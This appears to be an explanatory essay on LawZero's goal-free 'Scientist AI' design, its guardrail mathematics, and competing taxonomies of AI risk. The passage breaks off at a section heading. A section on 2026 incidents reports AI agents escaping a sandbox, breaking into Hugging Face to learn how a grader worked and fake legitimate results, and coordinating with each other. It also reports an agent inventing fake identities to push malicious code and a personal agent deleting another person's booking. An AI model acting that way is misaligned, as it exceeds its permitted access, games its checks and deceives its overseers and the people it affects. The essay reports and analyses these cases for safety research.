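# Accident, misuse and structural risk from AI systems without goals of their own

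## What is a non-agentic AI system, and who operates it?

A non-agentic AI system is designed to have no goals of its own and few means of acting, however much it knows. Someone asks it a question and it returns an answer, usually a probability. The leading AI companies mostly work on agents, which plan, use software tools and complete tasks with little supervision. Some researchers worry that an agent may start pursuing a goal nobody gave it, and they propose non-agentic systems as a safer way to get many of the same benefits.

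The most developed proposal is Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal whose early work on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, set it out with colleagues in February 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for it: helping scientists with research, checking AI agents' actions before they are carried out, and helping to build more capable AI more safely. That June, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an excerpt from a promotional book.

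### The three parts of agency

LawZero treats agency as a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI*, an overview for non-specialists by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and calls a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. In the overview's examples, a scale can only show a weight, a chess-playing robot can move the pieces, and a language model connected to the internet can do much more, including writing emails and running programs. Intelligence covers a system's ability to learn, remember and reason from what it has learned.

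On this account, a system is goal-directed if it favours one outcome in its environment over another, all else being equal. A chess engine qualifies because it ranks a win above a loss and chooses its moves accordingly. A classifier, which is a program that sorts items into categories, need not be goal-directed. Suppose developers train a program to tell from a scan whether a tumour is malignant, using log likelihood, a standard score based on the logarithm of the probability the program gave to the correct answer. If 30% of the tumours that look a certain way are malignant, the program scores best on average by reporting 30%, and the score favours neither category.

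If the developers count the malignant cases double, the best-scoring report for the same scans becomes (2 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.3 + 0.7), or about 46%. They may have a good reason to do this, since a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. But the output now leans toward "malignant" for a reason unrelated to the evidence, and Fornasiere and colleagues count that kind of lean as a preference.

Language models fall between these cases. A model that only predicts the next word of human text has no goal as a predictor. Developers can easily give it one by training it to follow instructions, rewarding it for answers people like, or wrapping it in software that sets it tasks. Even without this, it will often behave like an agent because the people whose writing it imitates are agents.

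Fornasiere and colleagues start from the idea that removing any one of intelligence, affordances or goals lowers the risk considerably. An intelligent system with goals cannot affect the world if it has no affordances, and even wide affordances give it no reason to act in any particular direction if it has no goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, narrows the affordances and is meant to have no goals. The argument about goals holds only for the system by itself, because a person using it can supply the direction it lacks.

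### How Scientist AI would work

People write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, and they are often wrong, so a model trained on raw text picks up their purposes and errors along with the facts. LawZero therefore plans to begin by rewriting the training data, a step it calls contextualization. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements as facts. It treats almost everything else as a "communication act", a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place.

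Contextualized training data records each claim as something a source wrote. The record that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth is true, even though his claim is false. The system treats the truth of the claim itself as an unobserved quantity and infers it from all the evidence. If someone flooded the internet with pages declaring the Earth flat, a model trained on the raw pages would drift toward that view. Contextualized records of those pages would mostly add information about the people who write them.

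LawZero trains the Predictor, the central component of the design, on these records. The Predictor takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. Language models also compute probabilities, but these are for the words that could come next.

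The mathematics behind this is Bayesian, which means that one starts from a prior distribution over possible explanations and shifts weight toward those that fit the data better. Write Q(y | x) for the Predictor's answer about statement y in context x. Training pushes Q toward

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ the dataset of n contextualized records. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers follow from the prior, the data and the class of models in use, and owe nothing to what the answers would bring about. An honest answer can still be wrong. The data may be thin or the prior poor, and a computer of finite size only approximates Pₙ in any case. The 0.05 for Montreal could be an honest answer and a bad forecast.

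For questions too hard to answer in one step, the system has a second component, the Explainer, which proposes hypotheses. (Fornasiere and colleagues call it the generator and the Predictor the estimator.) Given a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. The Predictor assigns probabilities to the statements in the sketch, and the system averages over several such proposals to reach its answer, which it can return with the reasoning. LawZero does not need the Explainer to be neutral. The Explainer may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the Predictor grades them properly, so the design depends almost entirely on the Predictor.

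The last component is the scaffold, ordinary software that passes questions to the Predictor, may call on other tools, and decides what to release. It includes a guardrail. Before the scaffold releases an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harmful event H twice, once supposing that the answer goes out and once supposing that it does not. The scaffold withholds the answer if

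logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α,

where logit p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p) and α is a threshold. On this scale a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts for about as much as a rise from 1% to 10%, so the check can catch a small absolute increase in a rare disaster.

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to an outcome on the designers' list of harms, and the user receives only the word "noprediction". The guardrail could also check actions proposed by another company's AI agent. In either use, people have to choose both H and α. Bengio and colleagues say that choosing H is a normative decision that humans should make, and that they do not try to settle it.

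### Consequence invariance

A system that only makes forecasts could still influence the world to make them come true. LawZero compares it to a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result correctly. He can forecast a Brazilian defeat and then throw the game. If developers rewarded a predictor whenever its published forecasts came true, training would favour self-fulfilling forecasts wherever the forecasts had any influence on events.

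LawZero's remedy is a rule it calls consequence invariance, under which training never rewards an answer for its effects. Developers compare the Predictor's answers with a fixed dataset collected beforehand. They may not adjust the system based on which answers led to good results after release, or choose among saved versions by checking which one's forecasts did best after release. Later events can enter training only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later round.

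The rule restricts how LawZero trains the Predictor but does not limit what the Predictor can forecast. The guardrail can work only if the Predictor can forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of its own answers. This raises an old problem that computer scientists call performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. For example, a published warning that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which can cause the bank to fail.

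LawZero's way around this problem is to ask the Predictor conditional questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the published answer were 2%, or if it were 90%. The scaffold then looks for a figure that would remain correct once the public has seen it. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to ensure accurate answers to such questions. Several figures may also pass the test. For example, the bank might survive after a forecast of 2% but collapse after a forecast of 90%, so either forecast would prove about right. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, under explicit, auditable criteria such as a preference for the less harmful outcome. That preference is a goal, and a sensible one, which people have written into code outside the Predictor.

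### The state of the project

Scientist AI is a research programme, and LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working product. The July 2026 paper offers a formal argument that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to yield a dangerous Predictor. It sets out the requirements for the contextualization process but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves much of the empirical testing to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as underway, with tests of each component at increasing scales. On 27 July LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components.

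LawZero's practical aims are narrower and shorter-term than the original proposal. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, found that it had about 40 staff, had not settled on an eventual product, and immediately aimed to build a guardrail to attach to other companies' models. In November 2026 Bengio told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that LawZero had shifted its research toward shorter-term goals because he now thought things could go wrong sooner than he had expected. Be Giant reported the same month that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail. That date is best read as an ambition, given the promotional setting.

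### The operator

Someone has to decide what to ask the Predictor and what to do with its answers. That person or organisation is the operator.

Suppose the managers of a dam ask for the probability that their reservoir will overflow by Friday if they keep the gates shut. The Predictor returns 4% and does nothing more. The managers must judge whether that is too high, given that opening the gates now would flood the farms downstream. They also chose what to ask, and could have asked about the farms as well. If they write a program that opens the gates whenever the figure passes 5%, the Predictor is no more of an agent than before, but the whole system now acts on a rule the managers set.

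Many operators are likely to be organisations. The companies that run AI agents would also operate the guardrail for them. Patriquin reports that a LawZero vice-president, Catherine Saine, hopes to work with AI firms such as Cohere, and the Canadian government has said it intends to collaborate with LawZero. For the general public, Fornasiere and colleagues hope that two limits may be enough. Users could ask only about facts, and could not ask what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. They accept that the system "could still be misused", and expect that access will need restriction and regulation.

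People use four terms for the ways AI can lead to harm. Misalignment means that an AI system steers toward outcomes its developers and users did not intend. Misuse is the intentional use of AI to cause harm. An accident is unintended harm caused by an error of the system or its users, without the system pursuing a goal. Structural risk comes from the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, and would largely remain if any one of those people were replaced.

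LawZero designed Scientist AI to guard against misalignment. Bengio told CBS News that even if that problem were fully solved, we would still have to make sure that humans do not turn very powerful AI against each other for wealth, for power or out of hatred. Harm is also possible when the machine has no goals and its users have no malice. The managers of the dam wish nobody any harm, but they could still flood the farms needlessly or let the reservoir overflow.

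## What does a split into misalignment and misuse leave out?

Researchers often divide the dangers of advanced AI into misalignment and misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) ask whether work to reduce one of these dangers makes the other worse. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI agents that are generally intelligent. A misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe itself, and an aligned one could help a malicious person cause one. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the danger of misuse. They don't claim that the two categories cover every danger, and they close by discussing social factors and the need for good governance.

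A split into misalignment and misuse leaves out harm caused by well-meaning operators, such as the managers of the dam. Anyone who treats the split as complete will conclude that if Scientist AI cannot be misaligned because it has no goals, the only remaining task is to keep it away from malicious people. In 2019 two researchers raised much the same objection to an earlier split between accident and misuse.

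### The last step before the harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noted that most people in the field divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Misuse meant using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. An accident meant harm from an AI system behaving in unintended ways. Their typical example was a self-driving car that misinterprets its surroundings and crashes.

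Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, objected that both headings direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers who look only at that step will mostly think of remedies that apply there, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, and people could intervene earlier in it.

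Their illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. According to a prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to start the war and to widen it. Mobilisation ran on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide fast and could not mobilise only part of their forces. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but whatever the answer, the example shows how a technology can make a disaster more likely without malfunctioning or being misused.

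Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose looking for earlier causes by asking how AI changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, and how existing ones affect what people do with AI.

AI can contribute to harm even when nobody misuses it and no system malfunctions. If AI gives large firms an advantage that grows with their size, markets may drift toward monopoly even if every firm obeys the law. Privacy may erode in the same way if AI makes personal data cheaper to collect and more profitable to hold. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss nuclear deterrence, where better tracking of hidden missiles could push even a defensive state to escalate first.

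Incentives can also affect the AI. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, engineers under pressure to impress Uber's new chief executive switched off a test car's emergency brake before its fatal crash in 2018. An investigator who looked only at the car's vision system would have missed this.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also distinguish the perspectives by asking how much the risk would fall if one agent behaved differently. Someone thinking about misuse imagines changing a malicious individual's motives or access, while someone thinking about accidents imagines a more patient, competent or careful engineer. Both assume that the risk would then fall a good deal. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations it would hardly fall at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

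The test is harder to apply than it looks, because we can imagine either the same person acting differently or someone else doing the same job. The Uber engineers might have prevented the crash by leaving the automatic brake on, but new engineers in the same jobs would have felt the same pressure to switch it off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe word their test in terms of changed behaviour, although their own example fits better if we imagine different people in the same jobs.

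### How "misalignment" took over from "accident"

In 2019 "accident" covered much of what researchers now call misalignment. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI safety researcher David Krueger wanted people to stop using the two terms as a pair. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) According to Krueger, the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had drawn the distinction to point out that AI could get out of control, and that misuse was therefore not the only danger. One of his readers, Evan Murphy, agreed that "accident" was a poor name for misalignment, but wanted to keep "misuse" for cases in which an AI is aligned with its operators and they do something unsavoury with it.

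Two years later Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrasted misalignment with misuse, and their summary of the argument didn't mention accidents. These texts show the vocabulary changing, but they don't establish who changed it or how quickly.

"Accident" covers cases that "misalignment" does not. A self-driving car that mistakes a lorry for open sky behaves in an unintended way, but it is not pursuing a goal of its own. This is an accident in the 2019 sense, but calling it misalignment stretches the term. The word "accident" also drew attention to the engineer who should have been more careful. Replacing it with "misalignment" leaves a term for AI with the wrong aims, but none for ordinary malfunctions or human carelessness.

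Operator error had no clear place even in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 classification. They defined accidents by the behaviour of the AI system, so their definition already excluded cases where a manager misreads a correct forecast. In everyday English, people would still readily call the result an accident, but they wouldn't call it misalignment.

### Schemes with four parts

Later writers have tried to cover more ground by adding headings. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, list four sources of catastrophe and match each to a type of cause:

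- Malicious use is the intentional cause. People use AI to do widespread harm, for example by making a pathogen.
- An AI race is the environmental or structural cause. Competition drives companies or armies to deploy unsafe AI, although this is in nobody's interest.
- Organisational risks are the accidental cause. Accidents arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that develop and deploy them.
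- Rogue AIs are the internal cause. An AI system pursues a flawed objective, seeks power or deceives the people in charge of it.

This scheme separates misbehaving AIs from accident-prone organisations, so it again includes human error. Hendrycks and colleagues compare organisational risks to the disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They mention companies that accidentally leak a model, neglect safety research or suppress their employees' concerns. They attribute much of this to a weak safety culture, which is a more useful diagnosis than blaming one careless employee. Their structural category is narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's because it focuses on competition. People's circumstances can push them toward harm in other ways, as when governments blunder into a war because they misunderstand each other.

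*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, uses a different set of four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It covers severe harm, meaning incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity, and its definitions are more exact than most.

In this scheme, misuse occurs when a user intentionally has the AI cause harm against the developer's intent. That definition doesn't cover a developer with bad intentions. Misalignment occurs when the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake occurs when the system produces a short series of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

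The classification depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use in an unusually broad sense. They ask whether the harm stems from the system and its training or from the outside world. If a loan-assessment program has learned to mark down applicants from a minority, the harm stems from the system, and they count the program as misaligned. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user at a funeral that nobody told it about, the harm stems from the outside world, and they count it as a mistake.

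Under that definition, even a predictor without goals could be misaligned if its training had left it with a bias. Only a narrower definition, which requires a misaligned system to steer toward some outcome, would exclude all systems without goals.

Shah and colleagues say that structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. This extends Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test to include AI systems. Shah and colleagues also say that the causes build up over a long period, so in principle people have plenty of time to respond.

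They define four areas and set two aside, including mistakes. They expect mistakes to be much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because with mistakes nobody is trying to defeat the precautions. Ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they think that testing, gradual deployment and automatic checks on an AI's actions can do the same for AI mistakes. They make two exceptions. An AI system might develop a harmful technology without recognising the danger, and armed forces might deploy unreliable AI because their rivals are doing so.

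Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks for a different reason. Each may need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer cannot supply by itself. A company's research plan can reasonably leave that work to others, but the plan is then not a list of the risks that matter, and readers can infer little from it about how large the dangers are. Shah and colleagues call structural risks "a much bigger category".

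The scheme still has no clear place for operator error. Suppose a doctor misunderstands a sound estimate from a hospital's AI and harms a patient as a result. The doctor intended no harm, so this is not misuse. The AI's estimate was sound, so this is neither misalignment nor a mistake by the AI. A more careful doctor would have prevented the harm, so it is not structural either. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are not exhaustive, and this seems to be one of the gaps.

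| What goes wrong | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone intends harm | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse |
| An AI pursues the wrong aims | Accident | Rogue AIs | Misalignment |
| An AI lacks information or skill | Accident | Organisational risks | Mistakes |
| People misjudge a sound answer | No clear place | Organisational risks | No clear place |
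| Incentives push people toward harm | Structure | AI race | Structural risks |

### Counting risks by actor and intent

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) lets readers estimate how much of the published discussion misalignment and misuse cover. It collects risks from existing lists and frameworks, with new ones added as they are found. The March 2026 edition holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The repository started from a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, which already separated dangers people create on purpose from those they create by mistake.

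Slattery and colleagues classified the 1,480 risks that had enough detail by who or what causes them, whether the harm is intentional, and whether they occur before or after deployment. They attribute 38% of the risks to humans, 42% to AI systems and 20% to neither alone. They classify 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as unclear or mixed. Most (62%) occur after deployment.

They also publish figures for the combinations. Adding these up across the stages of deployment gives the following grid, which totals 95% because they leave out figures below 2%.

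| Cause | Intentional | Unintentional | Unclear or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| AI system | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| Unclear or mixed | 2% | 4% | 12% |

Misuse is only part of the cell for intentional harm by humans. Slattery and colleagues call a harm intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, so the cell also covers the job losses a firm expects when it replaces its staff with software, even if the firm wishes no one ill. Misalignment in the narrow sense belongs in the cell for intentional harm by AI systems. Together these two cells hold 31% of the risks. Shah and colleagues' broader definition of misalignment would also include part of the 20% that AI systems cause unintentionally.

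On either definition, the 9% of risks that humans cause unintentionally, including operator error, count as neither misalignment nor misuse. Structural risk has no cell of its own because the grid classifies risks by which entity's decision or action caused the harm. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since many risks come from the interaction of people and machines. They list competition between developers in a separate classification by type of harm.

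These percentages show how often documents name a risk, not how likely or serious it is, so the 9% figure for operator error doesn't mean that operator error causes 9% of harm. A small share may only mean that people who write about AI are less interested in the subject. Only one person coded each risk, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way. The grid is still good evidence that the published lists go well beyond misalignment and misuse.

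### One death with four causes

A man comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The doctor asks an AI system for the probability that he has a blood clot in his lung. It returns 2%, she sends him home, and he dies of a clot that night. At least four explanations fit these facts.

Perhaps the developers rewarded the system during training whenever doctors closed their cases quickly. It learned to steer toward quick closure, and it reports low figures because doctors who see them discharge their patients. Its best estimate was closer to 15%, but it did not report that figure to anyone. Neither the developers nor the hospital wanted this, so the man died because of misalignment.

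Or the system was honest, but the man's nephew, who stood to inherit, worked in the hospital's records office. He tried changes to the file until the system's answer dropped low enough for a discharge, then saved that version for the doctor to find. This is misuse, even though the system answered every question correctly on the evidence it had.

It could also have been an accident. The man told a nurse that he had just come off a long flight and that his calf was swollen. The nurse told a colleague, but nobody entered this in his record. The 2% followed from the record, which the doctor assumed was complete. Shah and colleagues describe almost exactly this weakness, since medical staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, and they would call it the AI's mistake. But the man would also have died if the record had been complete and the doctor had asked only about a heart attack,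 and in that case the AI would have made no mistake.

In the last story, the record was complete, and the doctor asked the right question and got the right answer, that 2% of patients like this one have a clot. The regional health authority pays hospitals according to how quickly they clear their waiting rooms, and all of them now send home anyone whose risk is below 3%. The doctor thinks this is reckless, but if she admitted everyone above 1%, the queue would grow, the hospital would lose money, and her managers would overrule or replace her.

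Suppose 10,000 such patients come to the region's hospitals each year, and the hospitals send about 200 of them home with clots. A doctor who sees 50 of the 10,000 and admits them all will catch one clot on average, which leaves 199. She might have saved this man, but she would barely have changed the overall risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply their test to the level of risk because almost any single death would have been avoided if somebody had acted differently.

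The result of the test also depends on whose behaviour one imagines changing. One doctor or hospital changing course would make little difference, but if the head of the health authority rewrote the payment rule, most of the 199 might live. The risk is therefore structural when the test is applied to the doctor, but an ordinary policy error when it is applied to the authority. Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly note that legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives for everyone within a country at once, but no authority can do the same for rival states. The test is therefore clearest when applied to people or organisations of roughly equal power.

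### Boxes or questions?

Krueger objects to dividing the risks into accidents and misuse because he thinks the most likely disaster is neither. To him, "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen, which excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a malicious person who intended the outcome. Krueger writes that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal gain. He compares the situation to climate change and thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural.

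Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, replied that people can call something an accident and still blame someone for it, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. To Shah, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

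Shah's worry is serious. In the hospital, the doctor can point to her managers, the managers can point to the payment rule, and the health authority can say it never told anyone to discharge a man with a clot. But it's possible to explain why people behaved badly without excusing them. Another participant, Steven Byrnes, observed that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. An inquiry into the man's death could fault both the rule and the managers who went along with it.

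Byrnes wanted to keep some version of the distinction. When he tells newcomers that AI might kill everyone, many assume he means a villain using AI, and he needs a way to say that he means a disaster the AI's makers never wanted. But he agreed that a disaster could be neither an accident nor misuse. He imagined two countries at war, each with an AGI that does what its generals ask, and everyone on Earth dying in the crossfire. He would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse.

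Another difficulty is that "structural" may not be a kind of risk. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, describe structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. Suppose researchers release a language model because their careers depend on publishing, and someone uses it to produce falsehoods in bulk. This is misuse, but it also has structural causes. If any risk can have structural causes, it makes little sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural. Krueger recommends their post as a primer, but his claim about the large majority gives such a proportion.

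Clarke and Whittlestone do allow that someone could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, provided that person states the definition and accepts that its boundary is vague. Some cases would clearly fit. For example, competent companies with no ill will might hand over one decision after another to AI because they could not otherwise keep up with their competitors, until people had lost control of the future. It would be hard to describe that as an accident or misuse.

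In a later comment under the post, Clarke was more skeptical of categories. He wrote that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of all three. He thought it rather confusing to name each risk after the cause mostly responsible for it, and found it unclear what "mostly" meant. Another commenter preferred the legal scale, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident.

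Clarke's doubt about "mostly" is well founded. Suppose the payment rule led the hospital to cut the nurse who used to write down what patients said at the door. The man's remark about his flight then went unrecorded, and he died. Either a different rule or one more typed line would have saved him, so the death can't be divided into 60% structural and 40% accidental. An inquiry that has to assign it to one category will either retrain the staff or change the rule, and leave the other cause in place.

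Slattery and colleagues needed separate categories to count risks, and a company needs some way to divide its research. To work out why something happened, or might happen, it is more useful to treat the categories as questions, because the answer to all of them can be yes at once. Was the system steering toward something nobody intended? Did anyone mean to cause harm? Did a person or the system make an error? Would someone else in the same position probably have done the same? If Scientist AI works as LawZero hopes, the answer to the first question will be no, but the other three would still have to be asked about the people who use it.

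## Which risks would a system without goals remove?

If Scientist AI works as LawZero hopes, it removes one kind of misalignment, in which a predictor gives false answers because of the effects they would have. Such hidden goals are a serious concern. In 2026, AI agents built by leading companies repeatedly did harmful things that nobody had asked them to do.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, review three sets of incidents, all from cybersecurity tests. In one test, OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in software and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without open access to the internet. They got out through a service for installing software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had been passing notes and files to one another, more than 70,000 in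 all, and some 700 of these agents joined the attack.

The agents had already found a shortcut for calculating the codes. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, so they could make their results look legitimate. They expected the grader to inspect their activity records, but it only checked whether the codes were correct.

Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left their machines connected to the internet. One older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

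The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to measure the most they could do. One agent tried to reach its simulated target through an unrelated public software project. It submitted malicious code, created fake identities to support the change, and kept pressing the project's human maintainer to accept it even after the code had been discovered to be harmful.

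Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes the year's incidents as part of a longer history of misalignment. The agents' written reasoning gives some support to this view. Before the Hugging Face attack, one agent noted that breaking into outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote: "task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue."

Yann LeCun, who pioneered neural networks alongside Bengio, disagrees and blames the incidents on engineering failures, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*. Lu and Bengio's analysis partly supports his view. They identify ten kinds of failure and place five, including weak passwords and poor monitoring, in the surrounding system alone. They place two in the model alone and three in both.

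Better engineering would probably have prevented much of the damage, but a weak password doesn't explain why an agent would invent people to vouch for its code. Lu and Bengio also describe an everyday case, in which an Australian asked his personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and tested it by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man hadn't asked for this and told the agent to undo it, but it couldn't restore the booking.

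All of these systems were agents. The incidents are good evidence that the problem exists, but LawZero needs a separate argument that its design would solve it.

### Why a predictor might not acquire goals

Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to two stages of training. A model trained to imitate human writing can pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and later training then rewards whatever wins evaluators' approval. LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the pressure to please can appear as flattery that seems harmless or grow into deception and resistance to being shut down.

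Scientist AI changes the first stage through contextualization and the second through consequence invariance. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Bengio, compares the result to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

In the original 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues added that more computing power should make Scientist AI safer. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct set of probabilities, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They cited evidence that current systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception as companies train them with more computing power. If they are right, developers would no longer have to choose between a more capable system and a safer one.

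But real training always stops short of the best solution. A Predictor could be nearly right on average and still be badly wrong on the few questions that matter most for safety. Much of the July 2026 paper is about these imperfect Predictors, and analyzing them requires a way to tell which ones are dangerous.

### How the guardrail measures danger

The guardrail compares risks on the log-odds, or logit, scale. Suppose the chance of the harmful event H is 0.5% if the system answers and 0.1% if it abstains. The excess log-odds are

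logit(0.005) − logit(0.001) ≈ −5.3 − (−6.9) ≈ 1.6.

Answering multiplies the odds of harm by about five. The scaffold withholds the answer if the operators have set the threshold α at 1, and releases it if they have set it at 2.

The scale that makes the guardrail strict about rare disasters also makes it lenient about likely ones. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 50% to 60% scores only 0.4, although it adds 25 times as much probability as the answer that scored 1.6. With α at 1, the scaffold would release this answer and withhold the other. Operators who use one threshold for everything may not expect this.

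The measure also includes only the harm an answer adds, so silence counts as the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs separate analysis when silence carries its own risks. Dam managers who receive "noprediction" during a storm could well be worse off than if they had received a risky answer.

Small risks can also build up. Suppose α is 0.5 and the system releases ten answers, each of which adds 0.4 to the log-odds of the same disaster. All ten pass, but if their effects add up, the total is 4, which raises a 0.1% chance of disaster to about 5%.

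Bengio and colleagues therefore set another limit, A_safe, on the log-odds that the system may add over its whole period of use. They call a Predictor dangerous if it would exceed this limit even with its guardrail switched on. They measure the excess using the ideal predictor Pₙ, which draws exactly the conclusions that the prior and the data support, so whether a Predictor counts as dangerous depends on what the evidence can show.

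### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

The argument concerns harms that a single wrong answer would be unlikely to cause. To cause such a harm, a Predictor would have to repeatedly report to the guardrail that a risk was low when it was not, and these wrong answers would have to fit together.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe psychological harm to a certain number of users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would probably have to influence each user gradually, and the Predictor would have to wrongly classify its replies as safe at every critical turn. With 100 users and 100 critical turns each, the Predictor would have to make 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all of them would be 0.01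 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The calculation is meant only to give a sense of scale.

They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss, a number used in training that measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal ones overall. Predictors in the same band are about equally accurate, but they can be wrong in a vast number of ways, and they argue that very few of these would produce the pattern of errors needed for H. They sort by loss because training is supposed to make Predictors more accurate, and the remaining worry is that it might favour dangerous Predictors over harmless ones that are just as accurate.

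The last part of the argument is that training lowers the loss but never rewards a Predictor for what its answers cause after release, so nothing steers it towards a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues compare a dangerous Predictor to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find without some signal that you are getting closer. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, for example if they shared a feature that makes a network easier to train.

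Together these steps give the bound

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's settings are still random. C_bad is a ceiling on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band. With illustrative values of one in a million for R_shell and 100 for C_bad, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. If C_bad were instead a million, the bound would be 1 and therefore useless.

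For the proof, suppose that at some point in training the Predictor has a 30% chance of being in one loss band and a 70% chance of being in another. In each band, at most 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001 of the Predictors are dangerous. The overall chance that the Predictor is dangerous is therefore at most 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.0001. The same calculation works for any number of bands and at every step of training.

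### What is proved and what is assumed

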